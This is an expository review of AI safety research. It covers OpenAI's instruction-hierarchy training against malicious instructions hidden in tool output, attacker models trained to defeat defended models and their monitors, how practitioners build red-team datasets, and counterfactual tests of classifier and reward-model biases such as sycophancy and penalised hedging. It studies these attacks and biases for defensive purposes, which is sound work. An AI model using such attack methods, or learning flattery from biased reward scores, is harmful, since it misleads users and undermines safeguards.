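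A fixed test also stops being informative once models get everything right. On OpenAI's internal test of malicious instructions hidden in tool output, retraining raised the score from 44% to 100%. On fixed attacks, adding a monitor or a similar safeguard to the retrained model, GPT-5-Mini-R, brought little extra robustness and a larger loss of capability. The researchers then trained an attacker model to beat GPT-5-Mini-R on IH-Challenge tasks. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose steadily during training, and more slowly when the monitor was on. Fixed attacks can therefore understate a safeguard's benefit.

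Human attackers may also be too weak a test. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models while they train to resist it. In a replica of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the attacking model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company doesn't report how many attempts each side made. If the comparison was roughly fair, a model that resists paid workers may still be easy for an automated attacker to defeat.

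OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One version of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. But adversarial training has always looked best when the model is tested against the attacker that helped train it, as it was here. Testing against a different attacker, human or machine, would give better evidence of general robustness.

### New attacks on familiar tasks

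The 127 workers attacked the same kinds of task on which GPT-5-Mini-R had trained. Their results show that its resistance generalised from the machine attacks it saw in training to human ones. They don't show whether it would hold up as well on an unfamiliar task, such as managing someone's calendar.

OpenAI's evidence on unfamiliar tasks comes from fixed tests. On RealGuardrails, a set of realistic system prompts with conflicting user requests, scores rose from 82% to 89% on handwritten cases and from 88% to 95% on cases with distractions. OpenAI's largest reported gain on a public test, from 76% to 91%, was on one version of TensorTrust, whose tasks resemble those in IH-Challenge. OpenAI also reports that unsafe behaviour in general safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The live attackers worked only on familiar tasks, so a stronger test would have them attack the model on unfamiliar ones.

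The randomised trial of adversarial questions had found losses on ordinary material, so ordinary requests are worth checking here too. The rate at which the model's chat responses beat those of an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and a separate preference score fell from 46% to 40%. Scores on science and competition mathematics stayed level. OpenAI lists all these results under the heading "No capability regressions", but most chats involve no conflict between instructions, so users may notice the decline.

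Outside researchers can train on the dataset but can't easily check the retrained model, GPT-5-Mini-R, because OpenAI describes it as internal. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) uses 2,688 scenarios to test 32 model configurations that its developers could access through commercial services or run themselves. It is a useful independent test of instruction hierarchy in general, but it doesn't cover GPT-5-Mini-R.

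Chen and colleagues instead examined the contents of IH-Challenge and found no conflicts between two goals. They define a goal as what to do, such as "summarise this paper", and a constraint as a limit on how to do it, such as "in exactly three bullets". To create conflicts between goals, they had one language model propose text-processing instructions and another check them. They kept 99 and paired them so that each instruction applied to the message containing the other. For example, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. A program generates both the right and the wrong response.

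The researchers trained two small models on 9,544 of these pairs and tested them on four sets of more realistic tasks. They scored each model by dividing its performance under conflict by its performance on the same kind of task without conflict. The score rose by 34.3 points for one model and 19.4 for the other, which supports OpenAI's claim that training on simple, checkable tasks carries over to quite different ones.

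It is weaker evidence that the missing type of conflict itself matters. Adding the new pairs to part of HieraSuite, an existing NVIDIA training set, improved the results by 18.0 and 10.5 points compared with that part alone. But the combined set had 15,850 pairs and the original part only 6,306, so some of the gain may come from more training. Replacing some of the old pairs with new ones, as Nie and colleagues did in *Adversarial NLI*, would have separated the effect of the new pairs from that of more training. Chen and colleagues did not train on IH-Challenge or test attacks designed to beat their own models, so the question of adaptive attackers on unfamiliar tasks remains open.

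### How practitioners build and check red-team data

Few red-teaming projects have OpenAI's budget or such clear rules for success. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or used red-team datasets. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the findings mostly describe academic practice. The researchers first invited people behind widely used datasets and papers, so the sample probably doesn't consist of obscure or careless projects.

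The participants got their data in three ways. Some wrote new prompts, often with help from a language model. Ten reused existing datasets, sometimes to allow a fair comparison with earlier papers that had used the same data. Four used real conversations between people and chatbots, which came from organised challenges or from people chatting on their own.

Researchers who reuse a classifier or dataset also inherit earlier decisions about what counts as harm. One participant measured offensiveness with the classifier from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, Facebook's 2020 project, and said this meant accepting that project's definition of toxicity. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, because he thought their labels were wrong.

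Twenty of the 22 people saw red-teaming as a search for prompts that work, and judged it mainly by attack success rate and how much of the space of possible prompts they had covered. Several knew that a large number of prompts doesn't guarantee variety. One had found that BeaverTails, a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions, mostly contained rewordings of the same few. People who collected human attacks relied on varied participants and scenarios for diversity, but one pointed out that no collection can be representative because new attacks keep appearing.

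Success was just as hard to define. Some replies began with a refusal and then gave harmful information anyway. Others gave fictional bomb-making instructions that would not have worked. One participant couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one he worked in. IH-Challenge avoids these problems only because its rules, such as banning a word, are unambiguous enough for a script to check, which isn't true of questions like whether medical advice is dangerous.

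Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that practitioners tend to overlook context, the form of the interaction, and who might be harmed. Many datasets treat a request as equally harmful wherever the model is used. Nineteen participants studied single prompts and only three studied longer conversations, although the 2020 Facebook experiments had already found that bots became more likely to give offensive replies as a conversation went on. Participants rarely considered children, older people or other specific groups, and none had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming.

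In adversarial data collection, other people normally check whether an apparent success is real. Only eight of the 22 practitioners used any human evaluation, and most had no particular criteria for choosing the evaluators. The others relied on classifiers or language models, often because they had too much data for people to review. One participant's competition had produced more than two million chats. Dziemian and colleagues used programs to check whether an agent had carried out the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether its final reply concealed this. *IH-Benchmark* compared its model judge with human labels on 300 responses. The larger projects therefore commonly verify successes, but they usually do it with software, and people check at most a sample. That saves money, but if a judge accepts attacks too readily, its mistakes will end up among the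 apparent successes, as wrong labels did in the earlier experiments.

Regularly replacing old attacks is less common. IH-Challenge makes it fairly easy because its published examples leave the attack blank for a new attacker to fill in. But OpenAI reports only one round of its live human test, and doesn't report retraining on the successful attacks and then testing again. Reusing the same prompts for comparison also keeps old attacks in use. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their collection every quarter through new competitions. They also give each participating lab the attacks on its own models. The labs can use these to improve their models, which should make the old attacks go out of date even faster.

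## Counterfactual pairs, from text classifiers to reward models

A successful attack shows that a model has a weakness, but often not which part of the text caused the failure. Researchers use counterfactual pairs to identify that part. They first tried the method on classifiers, for both training and testing, and it worked better for testing. Researchers later applied it to reward models, where some of the same problems arose.

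### Editing a text until its label flips

In a 2019 study of counterfactual editing, Kaushik and colleagues gave crowd workers 2,500 film reviews and asked them to reverse the sentiment of each. Some workers swapped adjectives, while others put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm, or changed a rating from three stars to eight. Workers spent about five minutes on each edit and earned $0.65 for it. The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%.

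The edits help because workers leave words that don't express sentiment unchanged. In the original reviews, "horror" appeared more often in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, and simple word-counting classifiers relied on both words. A worker who turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one has no reason to delete "horror". Once both versions are in the training data, the word appears equally often with each label, so it no longer helps predict the label.

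One such classifier, trained on 1,707 original reviews, correctly labeled 80.0% of the original test reviews but only 51.0% of the edited ones, about the same as guessing. BERT depended less on these words. Trained on 3,400 original reviews, it scored 90.2% on original reviews and 86.1% on edited ones. Trained on the same number of reviews, half original and half edited, it scored 88.5% on original reviews and 95.1% on edited ones, a loss of 1.7 points and a gain of 9.

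The edited test reviews came from the same workers as the edited training reviews, so text from other sources is a better test. Compared with training on the same amount of unedited data, training on the mixture raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five types of model and these three sources, the mixture did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

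Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit premises and hypotheses from SNLI. Adding these edits to the training data weakened the shortcut that Gururangan and colleagues had found. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis got 60.2% of SNLI right after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% after training on the same number of original and edited pairs mixed together. For natural language inference, though, Kaushik and colleagues tested only on SNLI and their own edited pairs, so they had no evidence that the benefit extended to text from other sources.

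They also found that BERT could tell edited reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This matters for the later work because it means that even people who try to make only the necessary changes leave traces of their editing.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* uses edits only for testing. Experts, usually the people who had built the dataset, edited items from ten existing test sets. One item states that Colonel Collins followed a normal progression "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events, so a model that processes the sentence correctly should give a different answer.

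A contrast set is the group of edited versions made from one test item. The main measure, consistency, is the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. The models in the table were at or near the best of their time. Consistency, in the last column, is usually the lowest score because one mistake fails the whole set.

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
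|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Arithmetic questions about a passage (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Statements about two photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Deciding what a phrase modifies | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last task uses sentences such as "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", where "with forks" modifies "ate" and "with meatballs" modifies "spaghetti". The parser, which does well on the usual tests, mostly attached the phrase the same way whatever followed the preposition. An ordinary test set would probably never reveal this, because it rarely contains two sentences that differ only in this way.

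The edited items could be harder than the originals, so researchers who had not written them completed part of the test. They scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones. On Quoref, a question-answering dataset, their score dropped from 95.2 to 88.4, so greater difficulty may explain some of the model's 15-point drop there.

The experts worked without a model in the loop because they did not want the items to reflect one model's peculiarities. This avoids what happened in *Adversarial NLI*, where the model that writers had attacked scored zero on the resulting test. It also makes the test quick to build. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand items needed between 17 and 50 hours. But the researchers note that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model gets something wrong near that item, but a model may pass only because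 nobody tried the right edit.

### Edited examples against ordinary ones

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether edited examples are more useful than new ones for training natural language inference models. They trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 original and edited pairs from the 2019 work, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals that the workers had edited. They tested all three models on MNLI, whose text comes from other sources.

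Training on the edited data worked better than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on the same amount of ordinary data. The edited data was also less varied, with about 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200. A minimal edit reuses most of an existing sentence, so each new example adds fewer new words and constructions. An earlier study had found that workers take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one. Assuming this held, Huang and colleagues saw no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data, though they still thought edits were valuable for tests.

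RoBERTa did worse on one kind of challenge test after training on the edited data than after training on the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which introduces the word "not" without changing the correct label. The extra examples had apparently made the model rely more on negation.

### What incomplete edits teach a model

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. For example, a premise describes a woman whose two children are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". A worker changes "eating" to "drinking", which turns entailment into contradiction. Every other word in the pair appears once with each label, so a model trained on many such pairs learns to rely on the verb and ignore the other words. It will then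 miss the contradiction in "The three children near the lady are eating something", which a model trained on ordinary data might have caught.

They make the argument precise with a small mathematical model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature of the text equals y times the feature's strength s, plus random noise with variance 1. Robust features keep this relation to the label on all data, while shortcuts lose it on new data. The squared strengths of the robust features add up to 1, as do those of the shortcuts. A linear model learns a weight for each feature by least squares, the standard method of fitting a line.

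- With ordinary data, every feature gets the weight s/3, whether it is robust or a shortcut. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two.
- If workers edit all the robust features, these get s/2 and the shortcuts get 0. This is the ideal model.
- If workers edit only some of the robust features, the edited ones get s/(1 + a), where a is the sum of their squared strengths. Everything else gets 0.

The third case is the problem because an unedited robust feature stays the same while the label flips. The feature then looks just like a shortcut, so the model discards it.

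To compare the cases, Joshi and He use the average squared difference from the ideal model's predictions on new data. For ordinary data this is 1/6, or about 0.17. They conclude that incomplete edits do worse than no edits whenever a is below 0.77. However, their proof omits the correlation between edited and unedited robust features, which exists under their own assumptions because both follow the label. With that correlation included, the error for incomplete edits is

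(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)),

and the break-even point is a = 0.5. If workers edit a quarter of the robust signal, the error is 0.30, nearly twice that of ordinary data. If they edit three quarters, it is 0.07. The correction makes incomplete edits less harmful than the paper claims, but the main point stands: editing a small part of what matters can be worse than editing nothing.

Joshi and He then sorted the real SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, with 700 original pairs and 700 edited ones. The table compares these models' accuracy on three types of edit with that of a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

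| Training data | Tested on inserted words | Tested on replaced words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Inserted words only | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Replaced words only | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |

Each model improved on the type of edit it had trained on and got worse on the others. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases carried over better to other types, probably because such edits cover several of the narrower ones. It still did worse than training on ordinary pairs on negation and on changes of quantity. The negation test had only 80 items, so its figures are rough. Accuracy on MNLI rose when the researchers mixed in more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 pairs.

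Edited data beat ordinary data on MNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary data caught up and then did better. A larger training set with only 10% edited pairs mostly removed the damage to other types, presumably because the ordinary pairs still taught the features the edits hadn't changed.

The edits also strengthened the shortcut they were supposed to weaken, the association between negation and contradiction. Hypotheses containing a negation were more often contradictions in the edited data than in the originals. On MNLI items with a negation that are not contradictions, the model trained on edits scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for the model trained on ordinary data. The likely cause, as in SNLI itself, is that inserting "not" is an easy way to write a contradiction, and an instruction to change as little as possible makes it even more attractive.

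*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger and freer edits than the minimal ones people had made. In some tests of sentiment classification, the model's edits were better training data than the manual ones. This fits the view that the problem is a lack of variety.

### From labels that should change to scores that should not

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj and colleagues including Nitish Joshi, later applied counterfactual pairs to reward models. Its tests were designed to find scores that change too much after an edit, whereas the classifier tests were designed to find answers that failed to change.

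The right answer is harder to establish for a reward model than for a text classifier. When a worker edits a film review to make it positive, another person can confirm the new label. No one can confirm in the same way how much a list should add to an answer's score, so researchers need people to compare the same two answers.

### Rewriting twice

Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *RATE* and showed how badly a single rewrite can mislead. They took film reviews and misspelled some words in only those that began with a vowel. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews that began with a vowel to begin with a consonant, and vice versa. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, but GPT-4o also corrected the spelling without being asked.

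One review began with "It" and had many misspellings, and the reward model gave it −7.6. The rewritten version began with "Great", had no misspellings and scored −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with "It" again, and the score was still −5.6. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them gives the right result, that the starting vowel has no effect.

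For an answer y without the feature, the estimate is

effect = R(add(y)) − R(remove(add(y))),

where R is the reward model's score and "add" and "remove" are the two rewrites. The original answer does not appear in the formula at all. As the researchers increased the number of misspellings, the estimate from a single rewrite drifted further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

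Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is correct if the rewriter's unintended changes are the same, on average, in both directions, and if their effect on the score adds to the feature's effect without interacting with it. The proof doesn't cover skew, which measures how often one score is higher than the other. Suppose the feature adds 0.1 points to every answer, while leftover differences between the rewrites add or subtract 0.5 at random. The average over many pairs will still be about 0.1, but the leftover differences will determine which answer scores higher in each pair, so the skew will be close to 50%.

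The first condition is also doubtful for some features. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer uses labelled headings such as "Objective and Significance", while the specific answer is continuous prose. The rewrite that made the answer vague apparently also added structure, and the second rewrite removed it. Reward models strongly prefer structure, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may come from the headings.

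### Five features, a hundred pairs each

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each.

- For length, structure and jargon, they took questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.
- For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as one suggesting that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The rewriting prompt asked GPT-4o to agree with the user without going over the top, so this is a test of mild flattery.
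- For vagueness, they used 78 questions that people had written about research on language processing and generated 22 similar ones. A vague answer to such a question is plainly worse.

The three people who judged each pair also had to explain their choice. The researchers recruited these judges online for four of the features. The vagueness questions needed expert knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves, although they knew what the team was trying to show.

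Over N pairs, the two measures are

skew = (pairs in which the answer with more of the feature scores higher) / N,

miscalibration = (pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree) / N.

A reward model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on most pairs. Suppose that in ten pairs the reward model prefers the edited answer in pairs 1 to 6, while people prefer it in pairs 5 to 10. Both have a skew of 60%, but they disagree on every pair except 5 and 6, so miscalibration is 80%.

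Miscalibration can also be low simply because two judges usually prefer the same kind of answer. If each prefers the edited answer in 90 of 100 pairs, they can disagree on at most 20, even if they make their exceptions for quite different reasons. The two measures should therefore be read together.

### What the models preferred

The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. All were trained on the same Skywork collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, so they may have learned the same shortcuts from it, and their agreement is weak evidence about reward models in general. The table gives their averages.

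| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | About 15% | 80.7% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Below 50% | 71.9% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% | 77.3% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% | 85.7% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly lower than people's | About 50% | About 41% | 74.1% |

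Structure has the highest skew and the lowest miscalibration. The reward models prefer lists about nine times in ten, and so do people. These similar rates do not show that the models can identify when a list is a bad idea. Two judges who each chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, but chose their exceptions independently, would disagree on about 19% of pairs, not much more than the 15% observed.

Jargon is a more serious failure, although its skew is below 50%. People preferred the answer with more jargon in only about a fifth of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in nearly half. At these rates, the models would disagree with people on about 49% of pairs if their scores were unrelated to people's preferences. They actually disagreed on over 50%, so on these pairs a reward model's scores are practically useless for predicting which answer people would prefer.

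The results for length and sycophancy depend on much weaker human judgements. The agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, and leaves out pairs without a majority. Its minimum is therefore 67%, and three people choosing at random between two options would average 75%. Length and sycophancy both score below 75%. That figure is only a rough guide because people could also vote for a tie, but the majority vote on a single pair was clearly unreliable. A reward model that disagrees with such a majority 41% of the time may therefore be making few real mistakes.

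The overall rates are more reliable, because errors on single pairs partly cancel out. People preferred the shorter answer about two thirds of the time, but the reward models did not. On sycophancy, the reward models' skew was close to people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three chat models, all since superseded, as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers often use chat models as judges to compare other systems. These three preferred the more flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. They were most miscalibrated on length and vagueness. GPT-4o had also written the answers, which calls for some caution, but the difference on sycophancy is large. It shows that the judges used to evaluate reward models' results can have a problem that the reward models don't.

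Reber and colleagues had judged length bias to be less serious. When they compared the scores of long and short answers in existing datasets, several leading reward models seemed to score long answers much higher. With double rewrites, the effect was much smaller, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly a product of the simpler method. The two findings are compatible, because Reber and colleagues measured how many points length adds on average, while a skew of 60% could come from a very small advantage that appears in most pairs. Neither result measures how far a chat model trained on these scores would drift towards long answers.

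### Looking for the cause in the training data

To find out where the preferences come from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. A reward model could therefore reduce its training loss by scoring answers with either feature higher.

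They then calculated how strongly the difference in each feature between two answers correlates with which answer was chosen. On the counterfactual pairs, the correlation averaged −0.12 over the five features for people and +0.36 for the reward models, so people tended slightly to avoid these features, while the reward models had a stronger tendency to choose them. The researchers conclude that training can magnify small imbalances in the data.

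The evidence for this is fairly good for structure but weaker for the other features. An imbalance of 54.4% is small, and a reward model that reproduced it would still be far from people's dislike of jargon in the test pairs. For length, the correlation in the training sample was about the same as in the human judgements of the test pairs, where people mostly preferred the shorter answer, so a surplus of long chosen answers doesn't seem to explain why the models preferred longer ones. They may have learned this preference from a combination of features, or from the language models they were built on. The most direct test would be to train one reward model on the original data and another on a version with the imbalance removed, and compare their skews.

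The Skywork collection also includes OffsetBias, a dataset designed to reduce several known biases, including length bias, but the preference for long answers was still present.

### Repairing the reward models

To correct the preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs as follows.

1. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, for example jargon.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add jargon.
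3. The original chosen answer kept its place as the better one, and the rewritten answer became the worse one.
4. They trained the existing reward model further on these pairs. There were between 500 and 1,000 per feature, and for structure and jargon they added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena.

The labels need no new human judgement, because adding jargon to a worse answer should not make it better. But unlike the counterfactual pairs in the test, the new pairs contain answers that differ in quality as well as in jargon, and only the losing answer has jargon. A reward model can fit them by learning that jargon is bad, when it should learn to give jargon little weight. Deleting the contradictions that contain "no" from an inference dataset has the same drawback.

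*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a way to train a reward model directly to ignore irrelevant features such as formatting. The training data includes pairs of answers matched with a question that neither addresses, and labels each pair a tie. If one answer has bullet points and the other does not, the model learns not to reward bullet points by themselves.

The repair reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and narrowed the average gap between the models' skew and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The table gives the change for each feature, in percentage points.

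| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The average improved because of vagueness and jargon, the only two features whose intervals exclude zero. Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, because the models' skew was already at or below the human level before the repair, and lowering it moved it further from people's preferences. The intervals treat the scores before and after the repair as separate samples, but they come from the same pairs, so a paired comparison could have been more precise.

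Reducing the length skew was not enough to make the models agree with people. The repaired models preferred the longer answer about 45% of the time, much closer to the human 34%, but they disagreed with people almost as often as before.

Even the gain on jargon may not mean that the models got better at telling useful technical language from needless jargon. If their choices were unrelated to people's both before and after the repair, lowering the skew from 47.5% to 21.7% would by itself reduce disagreement from about 49% to 34%, a drop of 15 points, compared with the 17 observed. The repaired models still disagreed with people on at least a third of pairs, whereas a rule that always chose the answer with less jargon would disagree on only 20.9%. The repair seems mainly to have lowered the score for jargon everywhere, which is useful if the models overrate jargon in general but could hurt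 on questions from specialists who want the technical terms.

The researchers also combined 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness in a single repair. Miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, similar to the gains from the separate repairs.

### How far the repair answers the earlier doubts

Bharadwaj and colleagues reply that Joshi and He's finding concerns general-purpose edits, which can lack variety, whereas their own edits target specific features. This is a reasonable answer to part of the problem. Incomplete edits harmed the classifiers because the unedited robust features appeared equally often with both labels. In the new preference pairs, the chosen answer is still better in every way it was before, so the pairs should not teach the reward model to stop rewarding accuracy or relevance.

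The reply doesn't address the other finding, that edits can strengthen a shortcut nobody was measuring. One could check for this by training a reward model on jargon pairs and then testing it on sycophancy, length and the other features. The paper reports no such test. It evaluates each repaired model on the feature it was repaired for, and the combined model on the three features in its training data.

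Reber and colleagues examined a reward model that its developers had trained to correct several biases, including length. They estimated that the correction reduced length bias less than it first appeared to, and that it may have led the model to penalise complex answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and Fein (2026) surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none was published with the evidence needed to certify that it succeeded.

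Out-of-distribution testing was limited too. Most of the training questions came from a different collection than the test questions, but for structure and jargon, the extra training examples and the test questions both came from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o also wrote the edited answers for both training and testing, using the same rewriting prompts. A reward model could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of padding an answer or making it vague, so it might still overrate vague answers by people or other models. Testing on pairs written by another model would have been a simple check, and testing on a few hundred written by people would have been a better one.

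The only outside check was RewardBench, a public benchmark for comparing reward models. Average scores stayed essentially the same after the separate repairs and fell by about 0.9% after the combined one. This makes serious general damage unlikely, but the researchers call this check a coarse measure of usefulness. An average can stay the same while scores fall on one kind of question and rise on another.

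The researchers also did not repeat the comparison that Huang and colleagues made for classifiers. They did not train the same reward models on an equal number of ordinary preference pairs, so some of the change could come from the additional training itself. That is unlikely to explain the fall in skew, which occurred for all five features. The missing comparison matters more for miscalibration, where the changes are smaller and two of them go the wrong way. The researchers also did not use a repaired reward model to train a chat model, so we don't know whether the chatbot would write shorter and plainer answers, or whether people would prefer them.

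## Known biases in reward models of 2026 and the effects of correcting them

Two papers from 2026 fill some of the gaps that Bharadwaj and colleagues left. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for five biases and tried to remove most of those biases without retraining. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and Fein trained a chat model with a length penalty and measured what else changed.

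Three of the five reward models come from Skywork. They start from different language models but share a training method, so they are not fully independent. One of them, Skywork-Llama 8B, led the public benchmark RewardBench 2 at the time. The fourth, from the research institute AllenAI, is also recent. The fifth dates from 2023 and uses DeBERTa, an older language model. It scores 26% on RewardBench 2, while the other four score between 70% and 89%.

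### Length when correctness stays the same

To separate length from quality, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong however long the explanation is. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect attempt. The correct attempts averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct attempt to two to three times its length, keeping the same answer, which raised the average to 477 words.

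Each reward model compared the incorrect attempt with the concise correct one, then with the padded correct one. It should score the correct attempt higher equally often in both cases. A reward model may reasonably score the concise solution above the padded one, since few people want a 477-word solution to a school problem. The test counts a penalty for padding as an error only when it is large enough to make the incorrect attempt score higher than the correct one.

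The last two columns show the results after the correction explained below.

| Reward model | Picks concise correct | Picks padded correct | Concise, corrected | Padded, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
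| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa's 83.7% accuracy, the highest on the padded answers, reflects a bias toward length. When the two answers have similar lengths, the model does no better than chance, so it must be picking the padded answer because it is longer. The four newer models have the opposite problem. Their accuracy falls by 7.5 to 25 percentage points when a correct solution is padded.

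Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. That is plausible, but they did not compare the models with versions trained on uncurated data. They also report checking the original attempts for correctness but do not mention checking the padded rewrites. If the small Llama model sometimes introduced mistakes while padding, a good reward model should have given those answers lower scores. Occasional mistakes could hardly explain a loss of 25 points, though they might explain much of the 7.5-point loss.

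The penalty also seems specific to heavy padding. When the researchers later had another small model write 64 ordinary attempts at each problem, the correlation between length and score was within 0.03 of zero for all four newer models. Across the varied questions in RewardBench 2, the same models' scores still rose with length, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. A reward model can therefore overrate length on one kind of question and underrate it on another, which helps reconcile this result with that of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose reward models preferred the longer answer to general chat questions more often than people did.

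### Hedging, position, agreement and style

To test how reward models treat hedging, Fein and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from four datasets covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A capable reward model should score a correct answer above an incorrect one whether or not the correct answer is hedged, and it should score a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged wrong one.

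When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama 8B picked the hedged correct answer over the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It picked the hedged version of a wrong answer over the unhedged version 0.7% of the time. A chat model trained on such scores would probably learn to stop expressing uncertainty.

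To test sycophancy, the researchers added "I think the answer is" and one of the options to the user's message. The table includes only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion. An ideal reward model would agree with 0% of the wrong suggestions and 100% of the right ones.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
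|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 9.4 | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 22.6 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 27.1 | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The AllenAI model agrees with nearly every correct suggestion from a user, but a wrong suggestion also overturns its correct judgement more than half the time. This sycophancy differs from the mild flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, because here the user is wrong about a fact.

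The test for position bias moved the correct answer through options A to D. On the mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and between 7.6 and 17.2 for the newer models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it was at most 5.3 for the newer models. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the others favoured the first over the last. Few chats involve lettered options, but the effect also appeared when the question listed the options in an ordinary sentence. In that format, Skywork-Llama 8B's accuracy in mathematics differed by 24.3 points between the first and last places, though the difference was zero on one of the other datasets.

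Finally, Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text typical of a particular language model. They took 4,800 responses by 24 chat models and calculated how probable each response was under ten language models. They subtracted the median of the other nine models' values from each model's value to measure how much more typical the response was of that model than of the others. They then correlated this measure with the reward.

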